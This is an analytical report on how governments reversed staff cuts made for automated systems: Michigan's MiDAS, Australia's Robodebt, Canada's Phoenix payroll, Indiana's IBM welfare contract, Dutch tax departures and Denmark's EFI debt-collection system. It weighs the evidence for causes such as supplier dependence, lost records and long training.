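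Other claimants did face delays. In the five years before the pandemic, the agency resolved 74% of eligibility disputes within three weeks, against a federal standard of 80%. It made 85% of first payments on time, slightly below the 87% standard. A shortage of adjudicators could explain both shortfalls, but so could MiDAS. Gray, who became the agency's director in 2019, said the system raised more eligibility questions than staff could investigate. Comparable figures from before the layoffs would help distinguish between the two explanations.

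Competence is even harder to judge, because the agency didn't publish scores for the fraud determinations its staff made after August 2015. In the 12 months to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. That figure is a poor measure of staff competence because it covers appeals of every kind, and some may have concerned decisions made before August 2015. As in California, people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, and hearings often bring out facts the agency never had.

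The agency reports that the U.S. Department of Labor named Michigan the most improved state for program integrity in 2019 and 2020, and that the agency's head of investigations trained federal agents in 2022. Michigan clearly had some capable investigators by then, though awards for catching fraud don't measure how often ordinary determinations were fair.

Knowledge was less stable among the agency's leaders. When reporters asked in 2017 whether the agency had lost data while moving its records into MiDAS, a spokesman said that most of the leadership had changed since the move. The director who took over in October 2021 was the agency's eleventh in eleven years.

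### The pandemic took the investigators away again

On 28 March 2020, the agency moved its entire Investigations Division to other work, including claims processing. At the peak, weekly claims were 77 times their normal level. A few investigators returned on 22 May, and Deloitte consultants joined them in July. The agency fully restored the division in January 2021 and added 30 limited-term staff.

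The nine months it took to move the investigators back are a poor measure of how long it takes to rebuild a lost workforce, because the investigators still worked for the agency. It could have moved them back earlier if it had been willing to process fewer claims. The agency had given investigators their own division in 2017, but this did not stop managers from using them as reserve staff when claims surged.

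The investigators' absence coincided with heavy losses. An outside review estimated that Michigan paid $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion on claims that probably involved impostors, almost all of it in the first 90 days of the pandemic. But a programming error also let MiDAS pay some claims before its fraud check had run, from 5 April to 19 May, almost exactly while the investigators were away. We therefore can't tell how much fraud they would have prevented, and a few dozen people could hardly have checked hundreds of thousands of claims by hand.

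The agency also hired thousands of people in a hurry. It used staffing firms and brought back former employees and retirees, according to Michigan Chamber's *Chamber in the News*. WCMU's *Michigan Auditor General flags problems with hiring of unemployment workers during pandemic* (2022) reports that state auditors later found the agency had not properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 workers or made sure that all new employees finished their training. New contractors routinely worked for days or weeks before they were adequately trained, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan audit urges stronger background checks for future hires*. Bridge Michigan found that some recruits had convictions for embezzlement or identity theft, although the auditors did not report whether any of them stole from the agency. One temporary worker was charged over a $3.8 million fraud.

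These are the dangers of rebuilding a workforce faster than an agency can screen and train people. The 2012 layoffs explain little of the trouble, though. Keeping all 432 workers would have made the remaining staff of 800 about 50% larger, while the number of claims was 77 times higher. Experienced adjudicators could still have helped train the recruits.

The staff shortage continued after the pandemic surge, and the agency relied on temporary employees to handle a lasting increase in work. By October 2023, the Investigations Division had nearly 50 limited-term employees, whose jobs ran until at least June 2024. A $2.6 million federal grant paid for many of them. They were reviewing new identity theft cases and still closing old ones from the height of the pandemic. The agency opened 14,899 investigations in 2022 and 30,938 in 2023, about four times as many as in 2019.

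### Eleven years to replace MiDAS

The agency put people back into fraud decisions with one change to how it used MiDAS, but changing the system itself was much slower. During the first months of the pandemic, the agency asked FAST Enterprises, the Colorado company that developed MiDAS, for more than 150 program changes. It had been extending the company's contract a year at a time, and Gray acknowledged that the agency was not well placed to replace FAST when the latest extension ran out in August 2020.

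In its 2023 response to the auditors, the agency complained that "an aging system and vendor dependence" limited its ability to make necessary changes. One example was a court order to halt collections, which affected more than 1.8 million claimants and kept staff and the supplier's developers busy for most of a year. The agency also asked in June 2022 for a change to how MiDAS applied fraud penalties to pandemic claims, and was still waiting in December 2023, partly because of a legal review. The 150 requests and the repeated extensions support the agency's complaint, although it was answering critical auditors and had an obvious interest in blaming a system that an earlier administration had bought.

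On 15 November 2022, the agency chose Deloitte to build a replacement, according to *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). It signed the contract the following April and hoped to have the new system working by 2025. Employers could use the tax functions of the new system, MiUI, from 23 February 2026, and the benefit functions followed on 9 November, according to the agency's *General MiUI Questions*. By then, more than eleven years had passed since the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone.

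The agency closed its website, phone lines and local offices for a week to move its records (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). Claimants could catch up afterwards, but some faced late payments. The planned closure shows how much of the agency's ordinary service depended on a single system. It doesn't prove that the agency had no manual fallback, since the agency may have judged that taking claims on paper would cause more trouble than waiting.

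MiUI has probably replaced all of MiDAS, although the agency's launch statements don't confirm that it has switched off every part of the old system. *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026) names only the Michigan Web Account Manager, or MiWAM, the part of the old system that the public used. However, the agency promised in 2022 and 2023 that the Deloitte system would replace MiDAS. It says that claimants, employers and its own staff all use MiUI, and it has moved current and historical accounts into it. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, also writes that MiUI "completely replaces" the old system.

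Michigan continues to automate. State officials want MiUI to handle routine steps so that staff can spend more time on complex claims, and people can no longer file a new claim by phone. The law on human verification still restricts how the agency may find fraud, whichever software it uses.

### Which of the five causes Michigan supports

The evidence is strongest for supplier dependence. It delayed the agency in changing the software and in moving off it, but the agency was still able to return fraud decisions to people in 2015.

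There is also good evidence that the agency lost part of what it needed to decide cases by hand, especially its records. When staff took up cases that had begun in the previous computer system, the supporting documents were often no longer available, so even experienced adjudicators could not weigh them. In 2015, a supervisor at the state's hearing office sent back an appeal dating from June 2013 because nobody could recreate the agency's original decision. A contractor's report from September 2014 put these older cases at a third of the agency's workload.

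The evidence doesn't establish whether a lower budget baseline kept the 432 posts empty. Lower federal funding helped cause the layoffs, and temporary money later paid for many of the investigators, which fits how federal grants follow the number of claims. But these accounts don't describe the agency asking for money to restore the posts and failing to get it.

Training a Michigan investigator plausibly takes a long time, but how long has not been measured. The audits found that recruits were working before they were ready. This shows that they were poorly prepared in an emergency, but it doesn't show how many months an investigator needs to become proficient.

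There is almost no evidence of skill erosion in Michigan. MiDAS decided fraud cases alone for only 22 months, while the Finnish accountants had relied on their program for at least seven years. During those 22 months, Michigan's staff still handled some of the more than 22,000 cases that MiDAS passed to them. They often reached the wrong result, mostly because the agency averaged people's wages. Nobody tested whether they had forgotten how to investigate.

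## What happened when Australia restored human review after Robodebt?

Australia's Department of Human Services, now called Services Australia, used the Robodebt scheme to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. That was more than twice as long as Michigan let MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. The department then stopped relying on the software's calculations by issuing a single instruction to staff. The agency's large recruitment came four years later and had a different purpose.

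### What officers did before the scheme

The department had for years compared its own records with the tax office's. It picked out the files where declared earnings differed most from what employers had reported and where an overpayment was most likely. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of these files a year, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023).

A compliance officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The same officer assessed that information and only then decided whether a debt existed.

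Robodebt removed most of these steps. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described the change in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia. The department began to treat the tax figures as its main evidence of earnings, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them. It sent recipients a total and the period it supposedly covered, and anyone who did not prove it wrong faced a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty. Recipients could have to search for old payslips that an officer would once have demanded from the employer.

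### How averaging creates a debt

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax figures could cover a whole year, so the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no earnings. The tax office has A$13,000 on record for her, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, a debt of A$2,600. She actually owes nothing, and her employer could have shown this by confirming the date she left.

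MiDAS made the same mistake as Robodebt when it spread an electrician's wages over a whole quarter. Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay hardly varies. Officers had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, but a mismatch between two records is weak proof of a debt, though a good reason to ask questions.

### Stopping took one instruction

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 reviews under the first online version of the scheme, before 2017. A second version, introduced in early 2017, produced 681,292, and a third added 247,459 from October 2018. The total was about 1.15 million reviews, and the yearly rate was roughly 13 times what officers had done by hand.

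The version of the scheme introduced in early 2017 still used income averaging. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent by then, yet four in five of the reviews were still to come. In November 2019, the department reportedly told staff to investigate further before deciding that someone owed a debt. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible, said averaging would remain one of the ways to choose whom to contact, according to SBS News' *Centrelink halts 'extraordinary mess' robo-debt scheme targeting welfare recipients*. This was close to the old practice, in which a mismatch started an enquiry.

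The government's response puts the end of the scheme in mid-2020 instead, probably because it took time to drop the debts the scheme had already produced. Whichever date is right, officials were slow to accept that they needed the rule, as they had been in Michigan.

The public sector union warned in 2019 that the decision "will mean nothing" without enough permanent, properly trained staff. The union, which had an interest in more hiring, also said there was already a huge backlog of Robodebt cases.

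A 2022 Australian law required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling benefits for repeated failures to meet the conditions. Ministerial briefings from Services Australia (2025) show that the agency kept its existing process because it had been told that the law merely supported current practice. Automatic cancellations continued until the employment department paused them in July 2024. The briefings attribute this to that instruction, not to a lack of staff.

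The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, including a clear way for people to have them reviewed. The government accepted the recommendation but had not finished implementing it by November 2024, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024).

### How much of the staffing cut was automation?

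The agency had reportedly lost 3,800 posts before the government began rebuilding it. Robodebt can explain only a small part of that.

The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) says that recalculating one old debt takes between 7.5 and 30 hours. At that rate, the 20,000 manual reviews would have occupied roughly 80 to 330 full-time officers, or at most 9% of 3,800. The real number was probably towards the lower end, because pay records are easier to get when the job is recent.

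Other software, such as online claim forms, may have replaced more people. But the government also capped staff numbers, and Katy Gallagher, a minister in the Labor government that followed, accused it of spending years "gutting" the public service. She was attacking political opponents, but her explanation does not depend on automation.

The department did not need to restore human review at Robodebt's scale. By the same estimate, doing 1.15 million reviews by hand would have taken between 1,100 and 4,400 officers throughout the life of the scheme, far more than the old reviews could have kept busy. As in Michigan, much of the extra work could disappear once the software stopped creating it.

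### The recruits of 2023 had another job

Ministers have often presented the agency's later hiring as part of repairing Robodebt. The Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* (2024) mentions record investment "to put more humans back into frontline services", but its background notes list the 3,000 new staff as separate from the Royal Commission's recommendations. Katy Gallagher's *Albanese Government continues improvements across social security and Medicare claim times* attributes the hiring to rising waiting times after COVID-19.

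The government also funded the two separately, providing A$228 million for front-line services in 2023–24 and A$22.1 million over four years for the Commission's recommendations, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. One recommendation was to increase support from social workers, and the agency recruited more than 160 of them in 2024. The 3,000 front-line recruits mainly served people who were claiming benefits, using Medicare (the public health insurance scheme) or waiting on the phone. Hiring them shows how quickly an agency can rebuild a workforce, but it doesn't show how quickly this agency restored debt investigations.

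Services Australia rebuilt quickly once it had the money. The recruits started between late 2023 and January 2024. According to Government News' *Services Australia says outstanding claims reduced by 66 per cent*, the backlog of social security and health claims peaked at 1.35 million in February and had fallen to about 460,000 by 21 July. David Hazlehurst, the agency's chief executive, credited the "onboarding, training and now contribution" of more than 5,000 people. His figure may be higher than 3,000 because the agency was also replacing people who had left.

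Delays continued in the first months. SBS News' *Centrelink payment times* reports that the agency processed only 43% of benefit claims on time between January and April 2024. It also reports a backlog of 1.52 million on 1 May, which does not fit Hazlehurst's statement that the agency had cut the backlog by more than half. The two figures may count different kinds of work.

Services Australia's briefings compare average times before the pandemic with those during and after the recruitment:

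| | 2018–19 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age Pension claim | 75 days | 76 days | 37 days |
| Disability Support Pension claim | 88 days | 93 days | 53 days |
| Unemployment benefit claim | 24 days | 22 days | 9 days |
| New claim for Family Tax Benefit | 36 days | 47 days | 8 days |
| Wait on social security phone lines | 15 min 32 s | 30 min 37 s | 21 min 48 s |

The agency processed claims much faster than before the pandemic, but it did not answer phone calls much faster. The comparison of calls is slightly biased against the later years, because in 2018–19 the agency gave some callers a busy signal and did not count their calls.

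Processing of difficult claims improved more slowly. The national auditor found that the general backlog fell in 2023–24 but the Age Pension backlog did not, according to Accounting Times. From January to March 2024, the agency finished 38.6% of pension claims within 49 days, its worst quarter in the audit. The agency had said earlier that these claims were complex and that staff needed time to become proficient. The average time to process a pension claim then halved in 2024–25, after the recruits' first months. In July 2025, the agency was still training more staff for pension claims and expected further improvement as they gained experience.

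The agency's child support service, which sets and collects payments between separated parents, gained around 500 staff in 2024–25, an increase of 37%. But the average time to decide a domestic objection doubled from 97 to 194 days. This could be because the new staff were not yet fully trained, or because the service chose to clear the oldest cases first, which raises the average when those cases are finished.

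These results are evidence that rebuilding doesn't always take years. But the recruits joined an agency that already had about 30,000 employees, roughly ten for each recruit. An office that had cut four-fifths of its adjudicators would have far fewer people to train new ones.

The gap between the 2019 instruction and the 2023 recruitment is also a poor measure of how hard it is to reverse a staffing cut. In between, the agency took on temporary staff for the pandemic and the government changed, and the 2023 recruitment was meant to shorten queues. If the government had wanted more debt investigators in 2019, it might have got them sooner.

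### Did the gain last?

Most of the improvement in claims remained in September 2025. The agency completed 71.8% of its work within its time standards in 2023–24 and 89.3% in the nine months to March 2025. By September, unemployment claims were taking a day longer and claims for a parenting payment two days longer, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Labor delivering faster support for Australian families* (2025). The governing party had an incentive to report good results, so its admission of small delays is fairly believable.

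The improvement in phone waits was less secure. Callers to the benefit lines waited about 26 minutes in the week to 17 July 2025, longer than the average for the year that had just ended. Ta Nea reports that callers abandoned 12% of calls in one quarter, though waits had improved since the previous year.

An audit reported in February (Region, 2026) found that pensioners waited an average of 48 days for a decision because of complex procedures and limited staffing. The longest call wait exceeded an hour on 57.3% of the days examined. These figures describe the audit period, so they do not show that service had worsened again by 2026.

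In its 2024–25 budget, the government gave the agency temporary funding of A$1.8 billion over three financial years, ending with 2025–26, partly to keep its customer service workforce. The agency's average staffing in 2024–25 was 31,442, but its approved level for the following year was 29,612, almost 6% lower. It had exceeded its approved level in 2024–25, partly because it was replacing contractors with employees, so the lower level does not necessarily mean front-line staff had to leave. The Australian National Audit Office's *Services Australia* puts the agency's total budget for 2026–27 at A$8.5 billion. That total covers everything from computers to aged care payments, so it can't be used to work out how many people decide claims.

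### Debts that had to wait for the courts

The backlog of formal reviews, in which a specialist officer reconsiders a decision at the claimant's request, grew while ordinary claims were getting faster. At the end of June 2025, 72,772 reviews were waiting, about 34% more than a year earlier. They concern all kinds of decisions, not only debts.

About 16,000 reviews were on hold because of a legal dispute over income apportionment. If the total includes them, nearly 57,000 were waiting for other reasons. The agency began recruiting more review officers on 30 June, which suggests it had too few.

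Income apportionment was similar to Robodebt's averaging, but it was much older and used real payslips. For example, a payslip for A$700 might cover two weeks, the first at the end of one benefit fortnight and the second at the start of the next. If the payslip didn't show which days the person had worked, the agency counted A$350 in each fortnight, even though the person might have earned all of it in the first week. This was standard practice from at least the early 1990s until a change in the law in December 2020, and it was generally unlawful. Officers who looked at actual payslips could therefore still get a debt wrong by following the method they had been taught.

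Once officials noticed the problem, the agency stopped and restarted the work several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July to September 2021 | The agency pauses new debts and reviews that apportionment may affect |
| October 2023 and April 2024 | It pauses collection of about 150,000 existing debts |
| April 2024 | It restarts work on a small number of cases |
| August 2024 | A tribunal rejects the government's method for recalculating debts |
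| October 2024 | The agency pauses most of the restarted work |
| July 2025 | The Full Federal Court accepts the government's reading of the law |
| June 2026 | The High Court unanimously agrees |

This delay came from uncertainty about what the law meant, not from a shortage of officers. The agency moved staff to other work while it waited for the Federal Court, according to the Department of Social Services' *Public statement regarding income apportionment* (2025). The final ruling came almost five years after the first pause, according to the department's *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026).

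But staffing would then have become the obstacle. Apportionment had affected about 63% of a sample of 970 debts. If the same share applied to the 148,000 debts whose collection was on hold, officers would have had to recalculate about 94,000. At 7.5 to 30 hours each, that would have occupied 390 to 1,560 people for a year. The Department of Social Services warned that hiring alone would not solve the problem because the work needed expertise. The department was comparing recalculation with cheaper options, so it had some reason to stress the difficulty.

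Missing evidence would have slowed officers down too. Only two-thirds of the affected debts in the sample had enough information on file to be recalculated. For the rest, staff would have had to ask the recipient for the missing information, and perhaps employers and banks, some of which might no longer exist. Of the debts the agency could recalculate, 66% fell and 31% rose, and the median change was under A$100.

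The government chose to reduce the amount of review work. Since 30 January 2026, people have been able to apply for a payment of up to A$600 for each affected debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. Under the department's proposal for the scheme, officers would not have to recalculate the debt or contact employers. Gallagher and Plibersek announced in *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system* that the government would also waive accidental debts of up to A$250. The government expected this to remove about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, including some the agency would no longer need to raise. An agency that cannot quickly hire more reviewers can sometimes reduce the work, but taxpayers then bear the cost of debts that people may really owe.

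### Which causes appear in Australia

Long training is the best-supported explanation for the delays. Services Australia repeatedly said that staff needed time to become proficient in pension and child support work, and the pension figures fit that account. But the agency had reason to make its delays sound temporary, and it did not say how many months a recruit needed before deciding complex claims alone.

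The rebuilding is some evidence that budget baselines make staffing cuts hard to reverse. It depended on new money, part of which was due to run out in 2026. But most of that money paid for general service, so it is not evidence of how hard it would have been to win back the budget for debt investigations.

The missing pay details would have made manual work harder, but they are weak evidence that automation removed the option of doing the work by hand. Many of the payslips had never shown which days people worked, and some of the debts were decades old.

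It is unclear whether officers lost skills under Robodebt, because nobody compared what they could do before and after it. Experts were scarce, but that may be because the work had always been difficult. Dependence on suppliers played no visible part in the decision to stop income averaging, which the department carried out by telling its own staff to investigate.

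## Do other governments' reversals show the same pattern?

Michigan and Australia cut staff for several reasons, and only part of the loss was due to software. Canada's government, by contrast, planned its staffing cut and new software together, expecting a pay system called Phoenix to let far fewer people process the wages of its 290,000 employees. When Phoenix failed, the government arranged to add more pay staff than it had cut, but a large backlog remained nearly ten years later.

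Payroll is different from deciding claims. A pay adviser enters changes such as promotions, overtime and parental leave, answers employees' questions and corrects errors. The adviser rarely has to judge which of two people is telling the truth, and nobody doubts that the employee should be paid. But the job still took experience, because the government had more than 80,000 pay rules from over 105 union agreements and other contracts.

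### How Canada lost its pay advisers

Between May 2012 and early 2016, 46 Canadian government departments gave up about 1,200 pay adviser posts. A new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff. The net loss was 650 posts, or 740 counting only advisers. Another 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 people. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, mainly because each adviser would handle more employees' files.

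Pay advisers in Canada's federal departments had each handled 184 files on average, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Each adviser was expected to handle 200 after the work moved to a pay centre in Miramichi, and at least 400 once the Phoenix software was running. In July 2015, with the old software still in use, advisers in Miramichi were handling about 150. The auditors attributed this largely to a lack of training and experience. Many of the departments' advisers had not moved to Miramichi, so many of the centre's were new to the job.

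The fall from 184 to 150 files per adviser is hard to interpret. The 46 departments had 184,000 employees, which is only 153 files for each of the 1,200 posts. The figures are consistent if about 200 of those posts were empty or their holders did other work. Empty posts are plausible, since Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) describes substantial turnover among pay advisers in the early 2000s. If the posts were empty, the government removed fewer working advisers than posts.

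By July 2015, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, knew that the Miramichi centre could handle about 69,000 files. It had already sent the centre 92,000, and it went on to send another 92,000. At 150 files per adviser, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers to handle all 184,000, roughly as many as the departments had given up.

### More staff, and still a backlog

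Phoenix went live in two waves, in February and April 2016. To stay within budget, the project's executives had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. They had also cancelled the only pilot. The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and did not test it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problems.

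The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem. It then opened temporary pay offices around the country, and in spring 2017 it began hiring more advisers in Miramichi. By mid-2017 the government had hired, planned to hire or moved from other duties close to 1,400 people, on top of the 550 already at the centre. That more than made up for the 1,200 lost posts, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Even so, open pay requests had reached 494,534, and advisers complained of too little training and too much work.

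The government could pay for some of these people because it had cut the posts before it cut the budgets. It had planned to take C$210 million from the departments over three years, but in late 2016 and early 2017 it told them to keep the money and spend it on advisers. The departments therefore did not have to get the money restored. The C$210 million covered less than half of what the government expected to spend on pay problems over the three years. That estimate, C$540 million, equalled almost eight years of the promised savings and left out the cost of making Phoenix work as intended.

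The auditors warned that Canada might be repeating the experience of Queensland Health, an Australian state department whose new payroll system failed in March 2010. Queensland had a recovery plan within four months, but it still needed more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over C$1.2 billion, and it was dealing with leftover problems eight years later. The auditors mention no earlier cut in Queensland's pay staff, so bad payroll software alone may be enough to cause years of trouble.

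In Canada, the pay backlog stood at 233,653 transactions, affecting 133,619 employees, on 30 September 2025, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). About two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, and 7% were more than six years old. The backlog was well below its highest level since April 2023, 447,080, but the department was not on track to meet its target of clearing all transactions older than a year by March 2026. Just before Phoenix was launched, the pay centre had 95,589 open requests of any age. The 2025 figure is higher even though it counts only transactions that had missed their deadline, so the centre had apparently not got back even to that poor starting point.

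The government now plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial system. The first three departments are expected to switch in 2027, and all of them by March 2031. The preliminary estimate is more than C$4.2 billion, excluding departments' own switching costs. That estimate covers more than undoing Phoenix, because Dayforce is also expected to replace 30 personnel systems. The old pay rules remain a difficulty. The government and the unions have agreed on few simplifications, and the government expects to pay about C$4 million a year for extensions that let Dayforce process the existing rules.

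### Staff, software or the move to Miramichi?

The pay centre was falling behind before it had the new software. Its open requests rose from 41,774 in January 2015, when it finished hiring, to 95,589 a year later. Some of the increase came from departments handing over unfinished requests with their files, but the auditors also blamed centralisation.

After January 2016, the number of open requests grew by roughly 23,500 a month, about five times the earlier rate of 4,500. The number of files in Miramichi doubled at about the same time. At 150 files per adviser, the centre's shortfall in capacity rose from 23,000 files to 115,000, which is also a fivefold increase. On this crude arithmetic, the shortage of advisers could explain the whole acceleration if Phoenix, the more obvious explanation, had made them neither faster nor slower. The match is partly coincidence, because the government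 was adding staff during those months while faults in Phoenix were creating more work.

Phoenix had serious faults. Entering some kinds of data while it was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days.

Departments that had kept their own advisers also had problems. The auditors looked closely at two of them, and both had trouble getting accurate information into Phoenix on time. Across the government, the share of employees with a pay error rose from 30% in April 2016 to 51% a year later, but about 70% of federal employees depended on Miramichi. Comparing open requests would show how much the experienced advisers had helped, but by June 2017 the government had not finished collecting the number of open requests from the 55 departments.

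The move to the pay centre seems to have caused most of the loss of experience, because the centre was already short of experienced advisers while the old software was running. More of the existing advisers might have stayed if the centre had been closer to them, even with the same number of posts. Skill erosion contributed little to the loss, since experienced advisers left before Phoenix could take over their work.

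### Indiana moved its caseworkers to IBM

In Indiana, by contrast, most of the affected workers stayed employed but in a different role. Governor Mitch Daniels wanted to modernise the offices that handled food aid, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Until then, each family had dealt with its own caseworker. Under the new system, people would apply online or by phone, and a computerised queue would pass each task to a worker. The state still made the final decisions, so this was not auto-adjudication.

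IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008. The call centres could not keep up, and workers treated missing papers as a refusal to cooperate. The state stopped the expansion in January 2009 and decided to end the contract that December. It returned eligibility decisions to local offices but kept online applications, a combination that *caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) calls a hybrid.

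The counties that never got the system are a useful comparison because they went through the same recession. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found that one year of automation lowered enrolment by 15% in food aid, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid. They left out the two most populous counties, which were unlike the rest. For years before the change, food aid enrolment had moved in parallel in the counties that later got the system and those that didn't, which makes the estimates more believable.

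Catching people who didn't qualify is unlikely to explain all of the drop in enrolment, because the recipients who dropped out when they had to renew tended to be needier, with lower incomes and more disability. Among new applicants, the less needy stayed away.

Four years after Indiana abandoned its automated system, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used it than in the others. Some claimants had not come back, even though caseworkers were deciding claims locally again. This supports the premise that harm accumulates before a reversal, but it is little evidence of how hard the caseworkers were to replace.

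The estimates also combine the effects of several simultaneous changes. People in the automated counties lost their personal caseworker, waited on overloaded phone lines and faced stricter demands for documents. Matt Pierce, a state legislator, told Eubanks that the aim had been to save money by getting rid of caseworkers. But the state had transferred most of them to IBM, so the enrolment losses are better evidence about reorganising the work than about shrinking the workforce. Dependence on IBM also didn't stop Indiana from leaving a ten-year contract after three years, although IBM sued for breach.

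### Dutch tax staff left before the new methods arrived

The Dutch tax administration began a reform in May 2015 to become cheaper and more effective, partly by using data analysis to guide its checks and tax collection. It agreed a departure scheme with the unions, but many more employees took it than expected, and they left sooner than planned.

In 2017 the administration was still making too little progress in removing the jobs that the new methods were supposed to replace, although many people had already left in anticipation. It was recruiting that year, but more slowly than planned. The labour market was tight, and the administration had underestimated how much money it could spend on hiring, partly because of problems in the reform.

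This is a clear example of losing staff because of a forecast. It fits the five proposed causes less well, because they do not include a tight labour market, and underestimating the available money is different from having a lower budget baseline. The damage is also uncertain. In 2017 the administration did not know enough about how the departures were affecting its services, which is poor management but does not prove that the services had become worse.

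The administration now faces another large loss of staff. About 9,000 full-time equivalents are expected to leave by the end of 2028, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. These departures come too long after the scheme to attribute them to it without further evidence.

### Denmark got its debt collectors back

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, collected unpaid debts to the public sector. Its new system, EFI, was supposed to combine data from other government systems and automate much of this work. EFI started operating in 2013. In September 2015 the tax ministry decided to shut it down, according to the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen (2016).

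The number of debt-collection staff had fallen by a fifth, from the equivalent of 1,111 full-time workers in 2011 to 886 in 2015, according to the tax minister's answer to parliament in Lauritzen and Dirks (2017), *SAU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 315*. It rose to 926 in 2016 and averaged 1,050 in the first four months of 2017, slightly more than the 1,039 of 2013, the year EFI started. SKAT had reorganised several times, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that staffing returned to its 2013 level less than two years after the shutdown decision.

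EFI was only one reason for the earlier fall in SKAT's staff. In 2013 the government attributed the fall to other efficiencies and to a 2005 merger of local and national tax offices, according to *Faldende antal medarbejdere i SKAT følger af sammenlægningen* (2013) from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. *Beretning om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring*, from parliament's public accounts auditors, Statsrevisorerne, describes falling budgets and tougher efficiency demands between 2011 and 2014. In a statement to parliament, the responsible minister admitted that SKAT had not achieved the planned efficiency gains because EFI was delayed, and that unpaid debts were still rising.

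By the end of August 2015, these debts had reached 74.2 billion kroner. The ministry told parliament that it could not estimate what the total would have been without EFI, because too many other things affected the total (Folketinget's *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131* (2015)). That answer is reasonable, though the ministry had an interest in not blaming its own system. The audit office's *SKATs forvaltning af restancer* (Rigsrevisionen, 2014) had already linked the resources for debt collection to an expected worsening of the arrears.

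More collectors could not fix every problem. The ministry had planned improvements that depended on EFI, and after the shutdown it had to choose and adapt them again. The debt records also contained errors. Some came from public bodies that had supplied wrong information, and others came from EFI. New collectors working from these records had to check whether a debt was real before they could pursue it. One estimate was that SKAT could realistically collect about a third of the debt.

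### The four cases side by side

The last column lists only causes that the evidence supports, which may not be the only ones at work.

| Case | What was cut | What the software was expected to do | When staff began to return | When performance recovered | Which of the five causes is documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Phoenix | About 1,200 adviser posts, with 550 new posts in Miramichi | More than double the files per adviser | 2016 | Not by September 2025 | Long training; weak manual fallback |
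| Indiana, IBM | Personal caseworkers; about 1,500 of 2,200 staff moved to IBM | Process applications and renewals remotely | After December 2009 | Medicaid enrolment still 2% lower four years later | None clearly |
| Netherlands, departure scheme | More tax staff than planned | Guide checks and collection with data | By 2017 | Not established | None clearly; hiring money was underestimated |
| Denmark, EFI | A fifth of collection staff, only partly because of EFI | Automate debt collection | 2016 | Not established | Weak manual fallback, through unreliable records |

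Canada and Denmark rebuilt their staff numbers within about two years, although Canada's total includes planned hires and staff borrowed from other work. Performance took longer to recover in Canada, but the new staff's competence can't explain the whole delay, because they also had to deal with faulty software and a backlog of old errors. None of the four governments had to restore a rule requiring a person to make the decisions, as Michigan did after MiDAS, so these cases cover only part of what a reversal can involve.

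### Why these cases can't show how often cuts go wrong

All four cases, like MiDAS and Robodebt, attracted auditors, economists or parliamentary questions because something had gone wrong. There is little reason to hold an inquiry into an agency that cuts staff and never needs them back because its software works, or into one that notices a mistake early and rehires 20 people.

Published cases can make slow reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose 100 agencies cut staff for automation and 20 later try to reverse the cuts. Fifteen rebuild within a year, and five struggle for much longer. If investigators write about all five that struggled but only one of the others, five of the six published cases, or 83%, will be slow reversals. The true share is 25% of the agencies that tried to reverse a cut, and 5% of all those that made one.

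American welfare offices give some idea of how many cases go unexamined. In 2002, ten states had online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for food aid. By 2016 every state had at least one, Wu and Meyer report. Few of those changes are well known. Wu and Meyer use only a footnote to cover Texas's attempt to automate decisions about children's health insurance. The state hired the consultancy Accenture in 2005, tried the system in two counties, wrongly ended thousands of families' cases and cancelled the contract in 2007.

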